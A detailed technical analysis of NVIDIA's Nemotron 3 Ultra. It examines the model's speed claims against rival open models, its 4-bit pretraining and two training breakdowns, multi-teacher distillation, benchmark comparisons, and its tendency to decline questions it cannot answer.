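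The speedup from drafting can almost disappear on a busy server. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Ultra*, a set of instructions for running the model, includes tests of drafting with one guess at a time. In a chat test on B200 GPUs, drafting raised throughput from 181 to 201 tokens per second per GPU, but the server was also handling 18 requests instead of 16. In the only comparison with the same number of requests, an agent test on older H200 GPUs, the gain was 3%. When many conversations already keep a GPU busy with arithmetic, checking extra guesses adds noticeable time.

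### Is it really five times faster?

The headline figures come from a single test. NVIDIA ran each model on GB200 hardware in its 4-bit format, with 8K tokens of input and 64K of output, and measured the highest throughput per GPU. Ultra's throughput was 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B. In a blog post for developers, NVIDIA summarized these results as "5x higher throughput compared to other open models in its class", which doesn't match the Qwen result.

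NVIDIA also ran the models on different software, using TensorRT-LLM, its own program for serving models, for Ultra and the independent vLLM for the others. When Lambda tested Ultra on four Blackwell GPUs, with the same input and output lengths and 256 requests at once, it produced 3,404 tokens per second on TensorRT-LLM, 2,363 on a third program called SGLang, and 2,305 on vLLM. TensorRT-LLM was about 1.5 times as fast as vLLM in these tests.

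Taking that factor out of NVIDIA's results would leave Ultra about 4 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 3.2 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and barely faster than Qwen3.5. This correction is rough because Lambda used different settings for each program, its vLLM run completed only 450 of 512 requests, and nobody has shown how much the rival models would gain from TensorRT-LLM. Still, it suggests that Ultra is faster than GLM and Kimi but may not be faster than Qwen.

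The choice of task also favoured Ultra. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic limits how fast it reads, and the amount of arithmetic depends on active parameters. Ultra has 55B of these and Qwen3.5 has 17B, so Ultra needs about 3.2 times as much computation per token. When a model writes for many users, its speed depends more on the total number of weights the GPU has to fetch. Ultra has only 1.4 times as many, and Mamba-2 can make up for the difference. As this reasoning predicts, Ultra was about 15% slower than Qwen3.5 in NVIDIA's second test, which used 50K tokens of input and 2K of output.

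The second test is probably more relevant to agents. An agent that edits software or searches the web reads a great deal and often writes only a short command. NVIDIA's deployment instructions represent agent work with a typical input of 64K tokens and an output of 400. The server can reuse about 90% of that input from earlier steps, but that still leaves about 16 new tokens to read for every token written. In the headline test, the model writes eight tokens for every one it reads. That is a fair test of long reasoning but a strange choice for a model that NVIDIA sells mainly for agents.

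Ultra was still about four times as fast as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in the test with long inputs. NVIDIA's explanation doesn't account for this, because Kimi has only 32B active parameters and should process input faster than Ultra. Attention takes a lot of computation over 50K tokens, and Kimi's greater size leaves less memory for conversations, but the difference in software may well be part of the reason.

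NVIDIA included DeepSeek V4 in its accuracy tests but not in either speed test. The smaller version, V4 Flash, might have been faster than Ultra. It has 284B parameters, of which 13B are active. By NVIDIA's own reasoning, it should need less than a quarter of Ultra's computation to read a prompt and about half the memory traffic to write an answer. It also scored about as well as Ultra on several agent tests.

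### Speeds that customers get

Throughput per GPU matters most to whoever pays for the GPUs, while a customer notices how fast a single answer arrives. A host can raise throughput by putting more customers on each machine, but each answer then arrives more slowly. Lambda's 3,404 tokens per second works out to an average of 13 per second for each of the 256 requests.

Artificial Analysis measures the speed that customers get from hosted services. On 31 May, it measured over 300 tokens per second on a service that the hosting company DeepInfra had set up before the release. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Moonshot usually ran at 50 to 100 tokens per second. On 4 June, it reported over 400 on another pre-release service, BlackBox AI.

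These early services probably had few users, and speeds were lower once the public had access. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, a June article in the newsletter The Batch, gives an average for Ultra of about 183 tokens per second across several hosts, around three times the speed of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That ratio is the best estimate of Ultra's speed advantage for customers, since it compares services they could buy.

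It also casts doubt on another result from launch day. Artificial Analysis ran several models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns. Ultra finished fastest at every limit. But the firm estimated the times partly from each model's output speed, using the early BlackBox AI figure for Ultra and ordinary commercial speeds for the rest. At 183 tokens per second, Ultra would have needed more than twice as long to write its output. It may still have been the fastest, but by a smaller margin.

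The choice of host now matters more than the model's average speed. An autumn comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B (Reasoning)*, lists 355 tokens per second at CoreWeave, 341 at Nebius, 152 at Fireworks and 101 at DeepInfra, a third of DeepInfra's speed before the release. In November, MapleHill Labs' *Nemotron 3 Ultra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 268 at a host called KT and 32 at DeepInfra. On a slow host, Nemotron 3 Ultra can be slower than Kimi was for its customers in May.

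The time to finish a task also depends on how much a model writes. In November, Ultra took 4.3 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with a median of 14.0 minutes for large open models, according to the firm's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. Ultra used 61 million tokens for the whole index, compared with a median of 104 million. Writing less therefore explains a good part of the difference in time, perhaps nearly half. Ultra also scored well below the median on the same tasks.

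Prices give a rough check on NVIDIA's throughput claim, because a host that gets five times as many tokens from each GPU can charge much less for them. In November, however, the median price for Ultra was $2.40 per million output tokens, higher than the $1.84 median for large open models. This doesn't disprove the claim, because some of those models are much smaller than Ultra and prices also depend on demand and competition.

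## How was Nemotron 3 Ultra trained?

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text, doing most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. The run broke down twice. The team traced the first failure to a rounding problem but never explained the second, and ended training earlier than planned. Much of the model's skill with tools came later, from practice on tasks with checkable answers and from more than ten specialised teacher models that scored its writing token by token. Training with the teacher models worked well for agent tasks but poorly for very hard academic questions.

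### The training text

For pretraining, the stage of learning from bulk text, NVIDIA used a varied mixture for the first 15 trillion tokens and a higher-quality one for the last 5 trillion. Only about 11% of the mixture changed between the two. According to NVIDIA's charts, web pages fell from 49% of the text to 38%, while documents from PDF files rose from 5% to 13%, after the team filtered out the worst ones. General instruction-and-answer examples rose from 1.6% to 4%. Code stayed at 14%, mathematics at 6.4% and languages other than English at 5%.

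Much of this text is synthetic. In the first phase, a third of all tokens came from passages that language models had generated from web documents.

NVIDIA also added practice questions to the training data, modeled on the training portions of many public test datasets but not on the portions used for the actual tests. It tried this method on another Nemotron base model, which it trained on a further 100 billion tokens. The practice questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%, but the mathematics average barely moved. The finished Ultra base model scored 50.0% on GPQA, against 43.4% for the base version of Kimi K2. Practice with the question format could account for a lead of that size, so the lead is weak evidence that Ultra had learned more science.

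Training took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. It updated the model's weights about every 25 million tokens, or nearly 800,000 times in all.

The learning rate sets the size of those adjustments. NVIDIA raised it gradually over the first 200 billion tokens, held it constant for most of the run, then reduced it a hundredfold over the last 5 trillion. Large adjustments help a model learn quickly, and smaller ones let it settle at the end. This schedule became important when training failed.

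### Four-bit arithmetic

Labs usually train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a useful range, it groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor, plus a 32-bit factor for the whole table.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. A scale factor of 0.002 lets the format store it as 6. The smallest value above zero is then 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, and anything in the block below 0.0005 rounds to zero. One large number can therefore cause small numbers in the same block to be stored as zero. The format's advantage is speed, and NVIDIA puts peak 4-bit throughput on its GB300 chips at three times the 8-bit figure.

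Rounding errors are more dangerous in training than in a finished model, because each update builds on the last. NVIDIA first tested 4-bit pretraining on a 12B model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), using 16-bit arithmetic to simulate the rounding. It then used the real thing for Nemotron 3 Super and reused that recipe for Ultra, which has about 45 times as many parameters as the 12B model. The recipe has four main safeguards:

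- **Random rounding.** If small gradients, the signals for moving each weight, always rounded to zero, some weights would never move. The program therefore rounds them at random, the same remedy that worked for the Mamba-2 states.
- **Mixing.** Before calculating the weights' gradients, the program blends neighbouring numbers using random signs. This spreads a single very large value over its neighbours, and the blending cancels out in the multiplication that follows.
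- **Square blocks for weights.** The program uses each weight twice, once to make a prediction and once to trace the error back. Square blocks ensure that it rounds the weight the same way both times.
- **More bits for sensitive parts.** The last 16 layers, the attention layers' matrices, the draft network and the matrices that compress tokens for the experts all stay at 16 bits. The Mamba-2 layers' output matrices use 8 bits, because in the small Nemotron 3 Nano up to 40% of the values there became zero at 4 bits.

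Outside research supports the first two. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 7B parameters and measured loss, the average error in predicting the next token. 4-bit training that also used the paper's own correction ended with a loss 0.59% higher than 16-bit training. Without random rounding and mixing, the gap grew to 0.85%.

The recipe still loses information. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a growing number of gradients that were exactly zero, amounting to 7% of all parameters by the end of that model's pretraining. When NVIDIA trained Nano for a trillion tokens in both formats, the 4-bit version had about three times as many zero gradients as the 16-bit one. The harm seems to be small, because when NVIDIA switched a copy of Super to 8-bit numbers for 1.6 trillion tokens late in training, its loss improved but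 its test scores did not.

NVIDIA ran three short tests to estimate how much 4-bit training harmed Ultra, instead of training the whole model a second time at 16 bits, which a proper measurement would have required. It copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy entirely to 16 bits, and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. At first, the 4-bit model's loss was 0.25% to 0.28% higher than the copies'. By the end of the tests, the gap had grown to 0.33% and 0.34% for the first two copies and shrunk to 0.03% for the third.

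A gap of a third of a percent is small. At a loss of a little over 1.1, it means the 4-bit model typically gave the correct next token about 0.4% less probability. The 0.03% gap in the third test is misleading, because that test ran into the second breakdown and the gap closed as both versions failed. The gap grew in the other two tests, so a model trained at 16 bits from the start might have done slightly better than the copies did.

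In full comparisons on smaller models, the gap between the two formats was below 1% for Nano and below 0.6% for a larger model with 8B active parameters, whose test scores were about the same in both. NVIDIA therefore probably lost very little quality by training Ultra in 4 bits.

### The failure at 8 trillion tokens

In a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After about 8.1 trillion tokens, Ultra's began to rise.

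The cause was a change meant to save time. Large training runs divide each batch of text among many GPUs, which each calculate gradients for their share and then add the results together. To send less data between GPUs, the team had switched these sums from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The switch also applied to the running total that each GPU kept for the output layer. This 16-bit format has so few digits that adding 0.003 to 1 gives exactly 1.

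The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. The main model shares this layer with the draft network, which learns to predict tokens further ahead. NVIDIA gave each of the two extra predictions only 5% of the main prediction's weight in training, so their contributions to the output layer's gradient were small enough to be almost entirely lost when summed in 16-bit precision.

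The explanation is convincing because the loss for the second extra prediction started to spike before the main loss rose, as one would expect if the draft network's signal degraded first. Training also recovered when the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums. The failure was unrelated to four-bit arithmetic.

### The failure at 16 trillion tokens

The loss rose again at around 16 trillion tokens, and this time nobody found the cause. Switching the third copy to 16 bits did not help, so 4-bit rounding at that point is unlikely to have been the cause. But the copy had inherited weights from 16 trillion tokens of mostly 4-bit training, so the rise could still have come from earlier damage.

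The team went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and immediately began lowering the learning rate. It tried two schedules, one ending at 20 trillion tokens and the other at 25 trillion. Both avoided the failure, and NVIDIA chose the shorter one, describing the reduction in total tokens as a practical decision. The original plan was probably 25 trillion, the amount used for Super. Ultra is more than four times the size of Super but was trained on a fifth less text. NVIDIA has published no test scores for a version trained to 25 trillion tokens, so it is unknown whether the shorter training made the model worse.

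The split of 15 trillion tokens for breadth and 5 trillion for quality seems to result partly from this rescue. NVIDIA's charts show that the failing run was still using the first mixture at 16 trillion tokens, while both rescue runs used the second. So the published runs changed both the text and the learning rate. NVIDIA credits the learning rate, which is plausible because smaller steps are less likely to destabilize training, but these runs can't separate its effect from that of the new text.

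The team did find two warning signs. One was an uneven distribution of tokens among the model's experts. In a perfectly balanced layer, each of the 512 experts would receive 22/512 of the tokens, or 4.3%. In the first layer with experts, the busiest expert received 4.8 times that share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, or over half of all tokens. The typical layer stayed well balanced.

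The other sign was the size of the numbers passing between layers. In Super, these had grown in the early layers and then settled. In Ultra, they began to climb again after about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion. Both signs appeared long before the second failure and could help other developers spot trouble early. NVIDIA presents them as symptoms, and neither explains what went wrong.

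Ultra's base model is an average of many checkpoints. NVIDIA saved one every 25 billion tokens, combined them in various ways, and picked an average over a 500-billion-token span that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. This kind of averaging raised Super's test scores by 2 to 4 points while its learning rate was constant. Most of that gain disappeared once the rate fell, so averaging probably made little difference to Ultra's final quality.

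### Extending the context to a million tokens

Up to this point, the model had learned from passages of about 8,000 tokens. To prepare it for passages of a million tokens, NVIDIA trained it on another 33 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what it had already processed. In 92% of the updates, it trained on 24 sequences of 1,048,576 tokens each. The rest used sequences of 4,096 tokens, which kept its scores on short tasks from falling. Long documents with questions about them, and other long examples, made up 46% of the text.

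This stage could be short because Ultra has no position signal to adjust for longer texts. On RULER, the test of finding and combining facts, the base model scored 95.3% at 64K tokens and 76.8% at a million. The finished model scored 94.7% at a million, so later training, which included more long examples, raised the score substantially.

### Worked examples, then practice

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. NVIDIA packed these examples, roughly 70 billion tokens in total, into sequences of up to 515,000 tokens. They included about 370,000 command-line sessions and several million solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Other models, many of them Chinese open models, generated most of the solutions.

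The team discarded some software repair sessions even when the repair succeeded, because training on them could teach Nemotron 3 Ultra bad habits. The model that generated these sessions had kept undoing its own edits, kept reading files without changing any, left debugging code behind, or never run the tests.

Fine-tuning also introduced a "medium-effort" setting for shorter reasoning, starting from examples generated by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its own medium setting. In later training, the team adjusted rewards for length on about 2.5% of the prompts. On the tests in Artificial Analysis' index, medium effort used about 2.5 times fewer tokens and lost about 7% in accuracy.

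NVIDIA then trained Ultra using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which JetBrains also used for the last stage of Mellum2. Ultra made 16 attempts at each prompt, and a program or another model checked them. Training then made the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. Each batch held 8,192 attempts, and the tasks included mathematics, search, office work and safety.

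This stage improved performance on agent tasks the most. The score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 14.3% to 31.0%, and the score on simulated customer service for a telecoms company rose from 55.7% to 82.7%. Mathematics scores were already high after fine-tuning and did not improve. The model also became much more likely to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Its non-hallucination rate, which Liquid AI also reported for LFM2.5, rose from 4.8% to 46.3%.

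Such a job was difficult to keep running because it used thousands of GPUs to generate text, run tools and update the model at the same time. In a benchmark on about 1,000 GPUs, a fresh start took 38.8 minutes, mainly because every machine compiled the same code for itself. Saving the compiled code reduced this to 0.4 minutes. Of the remaining software failures, 56% came from the programs that generated text and 36% from the tools and the isolated environments they ran in.

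### More than ten teachers

As a model trains on more types of task at once, each type gets a smaller share of every batch, and progress on any single skill slows. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten separate versions of Ultra, each for one area, and used them to teach the main model, a method it calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's use of the same idea for an earlier open model.

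Each teacher had its own training. The software teacher learned first from examples, then from single steps, and finally from whole repairs that hidden tests marked as right or wrong. To stop it from looking up the answer, NVIDIA deleted the later history of each project and blocked downloads from GitHub. The search teacher learned to discard old results when its context filled up. The science and mathematics teacher trained on 40 billion tokens, largely solutions by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The chat teacher learned from the scoring model that NVIDIA later released as Ultra's fourth checkpoint, and another teacher specialised in resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents.

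For the single steps, NVIDIA used a method from *PivotRL* (2026). Running a complete task for every attempt is slow, so PivotRL starts from the middle of a recorded session and has the model take only the next turn. It keeps turns where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the model learns the most from them. It also accepts any reasonable action, while simpler methods require the exact command in the recording.

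Once the teachers were ready, the main model, called the student, wrote answers to prompts from every area. The matching teacher then processed each answer and calculated how probable it found every token. The score for one token is:

score = log T(yₜ | sₜ) − log S(yₜ | sₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the student generated at position t, and sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens the student had generated before it. S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assigned to that token. If the student assigned a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher assigned it 0.9 instead, the score is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, and training makes the token more likely.

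Over all areas, training maximizes the sum of these scores:

J = Σᵢ λᵢ · E[ Σₜ ( log Tᵢ(yₜ | sₜ) − log S(yₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Tᵢ is the teacher for area i, λᵢ sets how much that area counts, and E is the average over its prompts and the student's own answers. Maximizing J amounts to minimizing, at each position, a measure of disagreement called the reverse KL divergence:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v | s) · log( S(v | s) / T(v | s) )

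The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary and is zero when the student and teacher assign identical probabilities. "Reverse" means that the formula weights each disagreement by the student's probability. It therefore penalizes the student heavily for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. But if the teacher assigns high probability to a token that the student almost never produces, the student gets hardly any direct signal about it.

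Ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for a 60,000-token answer, whereas this method scores each token. According to *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the method, adding it to a standard reinforcement-learning program requires changing only how the scores are calculated. NVIDIA's version adds some corrections because the student generates text while training continues, so the text often comes from a slightly older copy of the student.

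NVIDIA ran the process twice. In the second round, it kept five teachers from the first and used five new or retrained ones, although *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* says NVIDIA rebuilt all the teachers.

### Which skills the student picked up

NVIDIA compares the student with its teachers using a recovery rate, the share of the gap between them that distillation closed:

recovery = (student after round 2 − student before) / (teacher − student before)

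On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line tasks, the student rose from 44.5% to 54.0%, while its teacher scored 50.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, the student rose from 25.6% to 26.7%, while its teacher scored 32.1%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0: (54.0 − 44.5) / (50.0 − 44.5) = 9.5 / 5.5 = 173%

Humanity's Last Exam: (26.7 − 25.6) / (32.1 − 25.6) = 1.1 / 6.5 = 17%

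The table shows these results and some of the others. GDPval consists of professional assignments such as reports and spreadsheets, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad math problems.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Telecoms customer service | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
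| GDPval | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Non-hallucination rate | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The 173% recovery is high partly because the gap was small. The student beat its teacher by four points. NVIDIA suspects that the student learned something useful for these tasks from the other teachers, since it did especially well on data science problems, which resemble office work. This is a reasonable guess, but NVIDIA reports no test without the office teacher. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is close to zero, and in another table NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point as noise.

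NVIDIA explains the contrast by noting that a teacher can only score what the student writes. On command-line tasks, the student already tries most of the sensible commands, and it learns from the teacher's scores which to prefer. The academic teacher was better mainly because it had been trained on billions of tokens of solutions that the student had never seen. If the student never attempts that kind of reasoning, the teacher has nothing to reward, and its scores for unfamiliar text may also be unreliable.

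The results for programming contests fit this account better than the 32% suggests. NVIDIA calculated that figure from a coding teacher that joined only in the second round. In the first round, the student learned from the science and mathematics teacher and matched its LiveCodeBench score of 90.0%. The student already solved most of the problems, so it was producing plenty of good solutions for the teacher to reward. The second round is harder to explain, because the student's score fell by a point despite a stronger teacher. A high starting score also doesn't guarantee success, since the student began at 84.5% in olympiad mathematics and closed only half the gap.

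### The warm-up experiment

NVIDIA developed the student and the teachers in parallel. Many of the teachers had learned from different worked examples and picked up different ways of working, so distilling from them directly gave poor results. To address this, the team added a warm-up before distillation, fine-tuning the student very lightly on the kind of examples the teachers had learned from.

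| Test | Before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA concludes that the warm-up moved the student's outputs closer to what the teachers had learned, which made the teachers' scores more informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, a light warm-up could not replace the extensive training behind the teacher's advantage.

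That may be right, but NVIDIA gives no scores for a student that had the warm-up and no distillation. For office work, the warm-up consisted of complete sessions by an unnamed "strong model" on tasks that NVIDIA had chosen for their similarity to GDPval, and imitating those sessions might have raised the score considerably on its own. Without the warm-up, distillation added only 6.4 points on GDPval and 2 on BrowseComp. The scores with the warm-up also match those of the final model after two rounds, and NVIDIA doesn't specify how many rounds the version without the warm-up had. The experiment does show that distillation alone was not enough for these two tests, but not how much of the remaining gain came from the teachers' scores.

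### What did not help

During distillation, NVIDIA found no benefit in having the student model write several answers to each prompt, so it had the student write only one. Running agents through complete tasks was inefficient because some tasks took far longer than others and held up the rest, so NVIDIA mostly used single turns. It doesn't know whether the student would have learned more from complete tasks.

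At each position, NVIDIA scores only the token that the student wrote, although the teacher calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In early experiments, training the student to match all of these probabilities, or just the highest ones, never improved the results, and it made them worse on Terminal-Bench and some other agent tests. This is surprising because the extra probabilities should give the student more information. NVIDIA suspects that when the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher, most of the probabilities are noise, and matching them all amplifies that noise.

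*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports stable training with the full version, in which a 250B model learned from twelve teachers by matching the whole vocabulary. This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's finding, since training can be stable without improving scores, but it suggests that the problem may lie in how well the student and teachers fit together. NVIDIA warns against treating its failed variants as bad ideas. It wanted to give the student and all its teachers the same fine-tuning before they specialised, which might have made the warm-up unnecessary, but it ran out of time and resources.

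Researchers have since questioned more basic parts of the method. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls distillation from several teachers a common approach and examines whether its usual objective, the reverse KL divergence, is necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study of two simpler methods. Carefully tuned training on text that the student had not written matched distillation from several teachers, and averaging the weights of specialised models recovered most of the gains. If these results hold for models as large as Ultra, NVIDIA could have had much of the benefit with less work.

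NVIDIA later used another form of distillation for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October. It trained each new model for a trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as teacher, so Ultra was the teacher for the new Super.

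## How good was Nemotron 3 Ultra beside Chinese and closed models?

When it came out, Nemotron 3 Ultra was the strongest American open-weight model overall, but the best Chinese open models beat it and the best closed models were further ahead. NVIDIA claimed "on-par accuracy" with leading open models, and its own results support that for GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 but not for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ultra stood out for declining questions it couldn't answer. Newer models have since overtaken it, and by November it scored about half as much as the typical large open model.

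### The independent score at launch

Artificial Analysis gave Ultra 48 on its Intelligence Index. The next American open models were Google's Gemma 4 31B with 39, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with 36 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 33. The Decoder reports 54 for Kimi K2.6 and 61 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ultra was closer to Kimi than to Gemma. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5.

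The index is a weighted average of test scores, and the tests change from version to version, as the history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows. Version 4.0, in use at the launch, combined ten tests in four groups that counted equally:

- **Agent work:** GDPval's professional assignments and the telecoms customer service test
- **Coding:** a hard selection from Terminal-Bench, and SciCode, which sets programming problems from scientific research
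- **General:** AA-Omniscience for factual recall, IFBench for following precise instructions, and AA-LCR for reasoning over long documents
- **Science:** GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems

The leading closed models scored between 48 and 51 in January, when this version was new. Ultra reached the lower end of that range about five months later, though the firm adjusted some of the tests in between.

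Ultra has some weak spots that its average doesn't show. Gemma 4 31B, with about an eighteenth of Ultra's parameters, scored roughly a point higher on the coding group. Ultra scored 3% on CritPt, no better than Nemotron 3 Super.

### Does the claim of equal accuracy hold up?

NVIDIA's technical report compares Ultra with six other open models in a 35-row results table. Ultra leads outright in two rows, comes second in three and comes sixth in eleven. The table below shows how often Ultra scored higher or lower than each rival. Some cells in NVIDIA's table are empty, so the totals differ between rivals.

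| Rival | Rows compared | Ultra higher | Equal | Ultra lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax 2.7 | 31 | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35 | 18 | 1 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33 | 16 | 0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 11 | 0 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35 | 8 | 0 | 27 |

This is a crude measure, because many of the differences are under a point and the customer service test fills five rows. It still shows a clear pattern, with Ultra about level with GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 and behind Kimi and both DeepSeek models. The most awkward result for NVIDIA is the loss to V4 Flash, which is only about half Ultra's size.

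NVIDIA made its accuracy claim alongside a speed claim. Ultra is clearly faster than GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but perhaps not Qwen3.5. GLM-5.1 is the only one of the three that Ultra both matches in accuracy and clearly beats in speed.

The size of the gaps varies a lot by subject:

| Test | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 | V4 Pro | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 54.2 |
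| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.9 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| GDPval | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 54.6 | 50.2 |
| BrowseComp | 44.4 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 40.5 | 59.4 | 46.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| GPQA | 87.0 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 26.7 | 27.2 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 37.4 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
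| IFBench | 81.7 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| RULER at 1M tokens | 94.7 | – | – | 90.1 | 94.2 | 87.7 |

The GDPval percentages appear to be converted Elo ratings, not shares of tasks completed. Elo ratings come from judges comparing two models' work side by side. Subtracting 500 from GLM-5.1's rating of 1,594 and dividing by 2,000 gives exactly 54.7%, and the same calculation works for Kimi and Qwen. The eight-point gap between GLM-5.1 and Ultra is therefore 160 rating points. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer GLM's work about 72% of the time.

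Ultra's clearest weakness was looking things up. It trailed Kimi by 17 points on BrowseComp, a web search test. It matched GLM-5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but tools added 23 points to GLM's score and only 11 to Ultra's. On a financial analysis test, web search lowered Ultra's score from 60.1% to 53.7%, while no other model lost more than 2.3 points. Better distillation would not have closed the BrowseComp gap, because the teacher NVIDIA trained for search scored only 51.0%.

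Ultra looks better in mathematics with tools, where it came second on both tests, partly because some rivals scored lower with tools than without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 93.0% to 85.4% on IMOAnswerBench, and Kimi fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on Apex-Shortlist. A model that can check its calculations with Python should not normally lose points. NVIDIA ran every model under the same conditions, but its tool setup may have suited some of them badly.

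Ultra came first on RULER at a million tokens, but it had only three competitors, because GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 accept at most 256K, and it beat V4 Pro by only half a point. On two tests that require more reasoning over long documents than RULER does, Ultra came sixth of seven (AA-LCR) and third of four (LongBench v2).

All these scores come from the 16-bit version of Ultra, but NVIDIA measured its speed on the 4-bit version, which it recommends using. The 4-bit version scored 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 41.4% on BrowseComp and 69.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, each two to three points lower. With its 94.0% on RULER, Ultra would lose first place to V4 Pro, but its 82.3% on IFBench would put it just ahead of V4 Flash. Most other scores barely changed, and the index fell only from 48.2 to 47.7. NVIDIA used a newer version of its test software for the 4-bit model, so compression may not explain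 all of the loss.

NVIDIA presented Ultra more favorably in a blog post for developers. It chose seven tests and three rivals (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5), and Ultra came first or joint first on PinchBench, IFBench, ProfBench and RULER. The technical report also includes DeepSeek's models, and of those four tests, Ultra leads only on RULER. The blog post also gives Ultra a GDPval rating of 1,448, while Artificial Analysis published a rating of 1,378 on launch day.

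### Declining to answer

Ultra's other first place is for its non-hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where it declined to answer 78.7% of the questions it didn't get right. A model can raise this rate without knowing more, by declining whenever it is unsure. Ultra answered only 24.1% of all the questions correctly, the second-lowest accuracy of the seven models.

NVIDIA trained for this directly by rewarding one of the teacher models for abstaining when it was uncertain. It adjusted the size of the reward during training so that the model would not decline to answer too often. The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions.

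| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 21 | 20 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31 | 23 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36 | 21 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36 | 59 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47 | 50 | 3 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gets about twice as many questions right as Ultra, but it almost never declines to answer, and half of its answers are wrong. Someone who can't check the answers may well prefer Ultra. Kimi gets 11 more questions right than Ultra and only 5 more wrong, so Ultra comes out ahead of Kimi only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible in medicine or law, but less so for casual questions.

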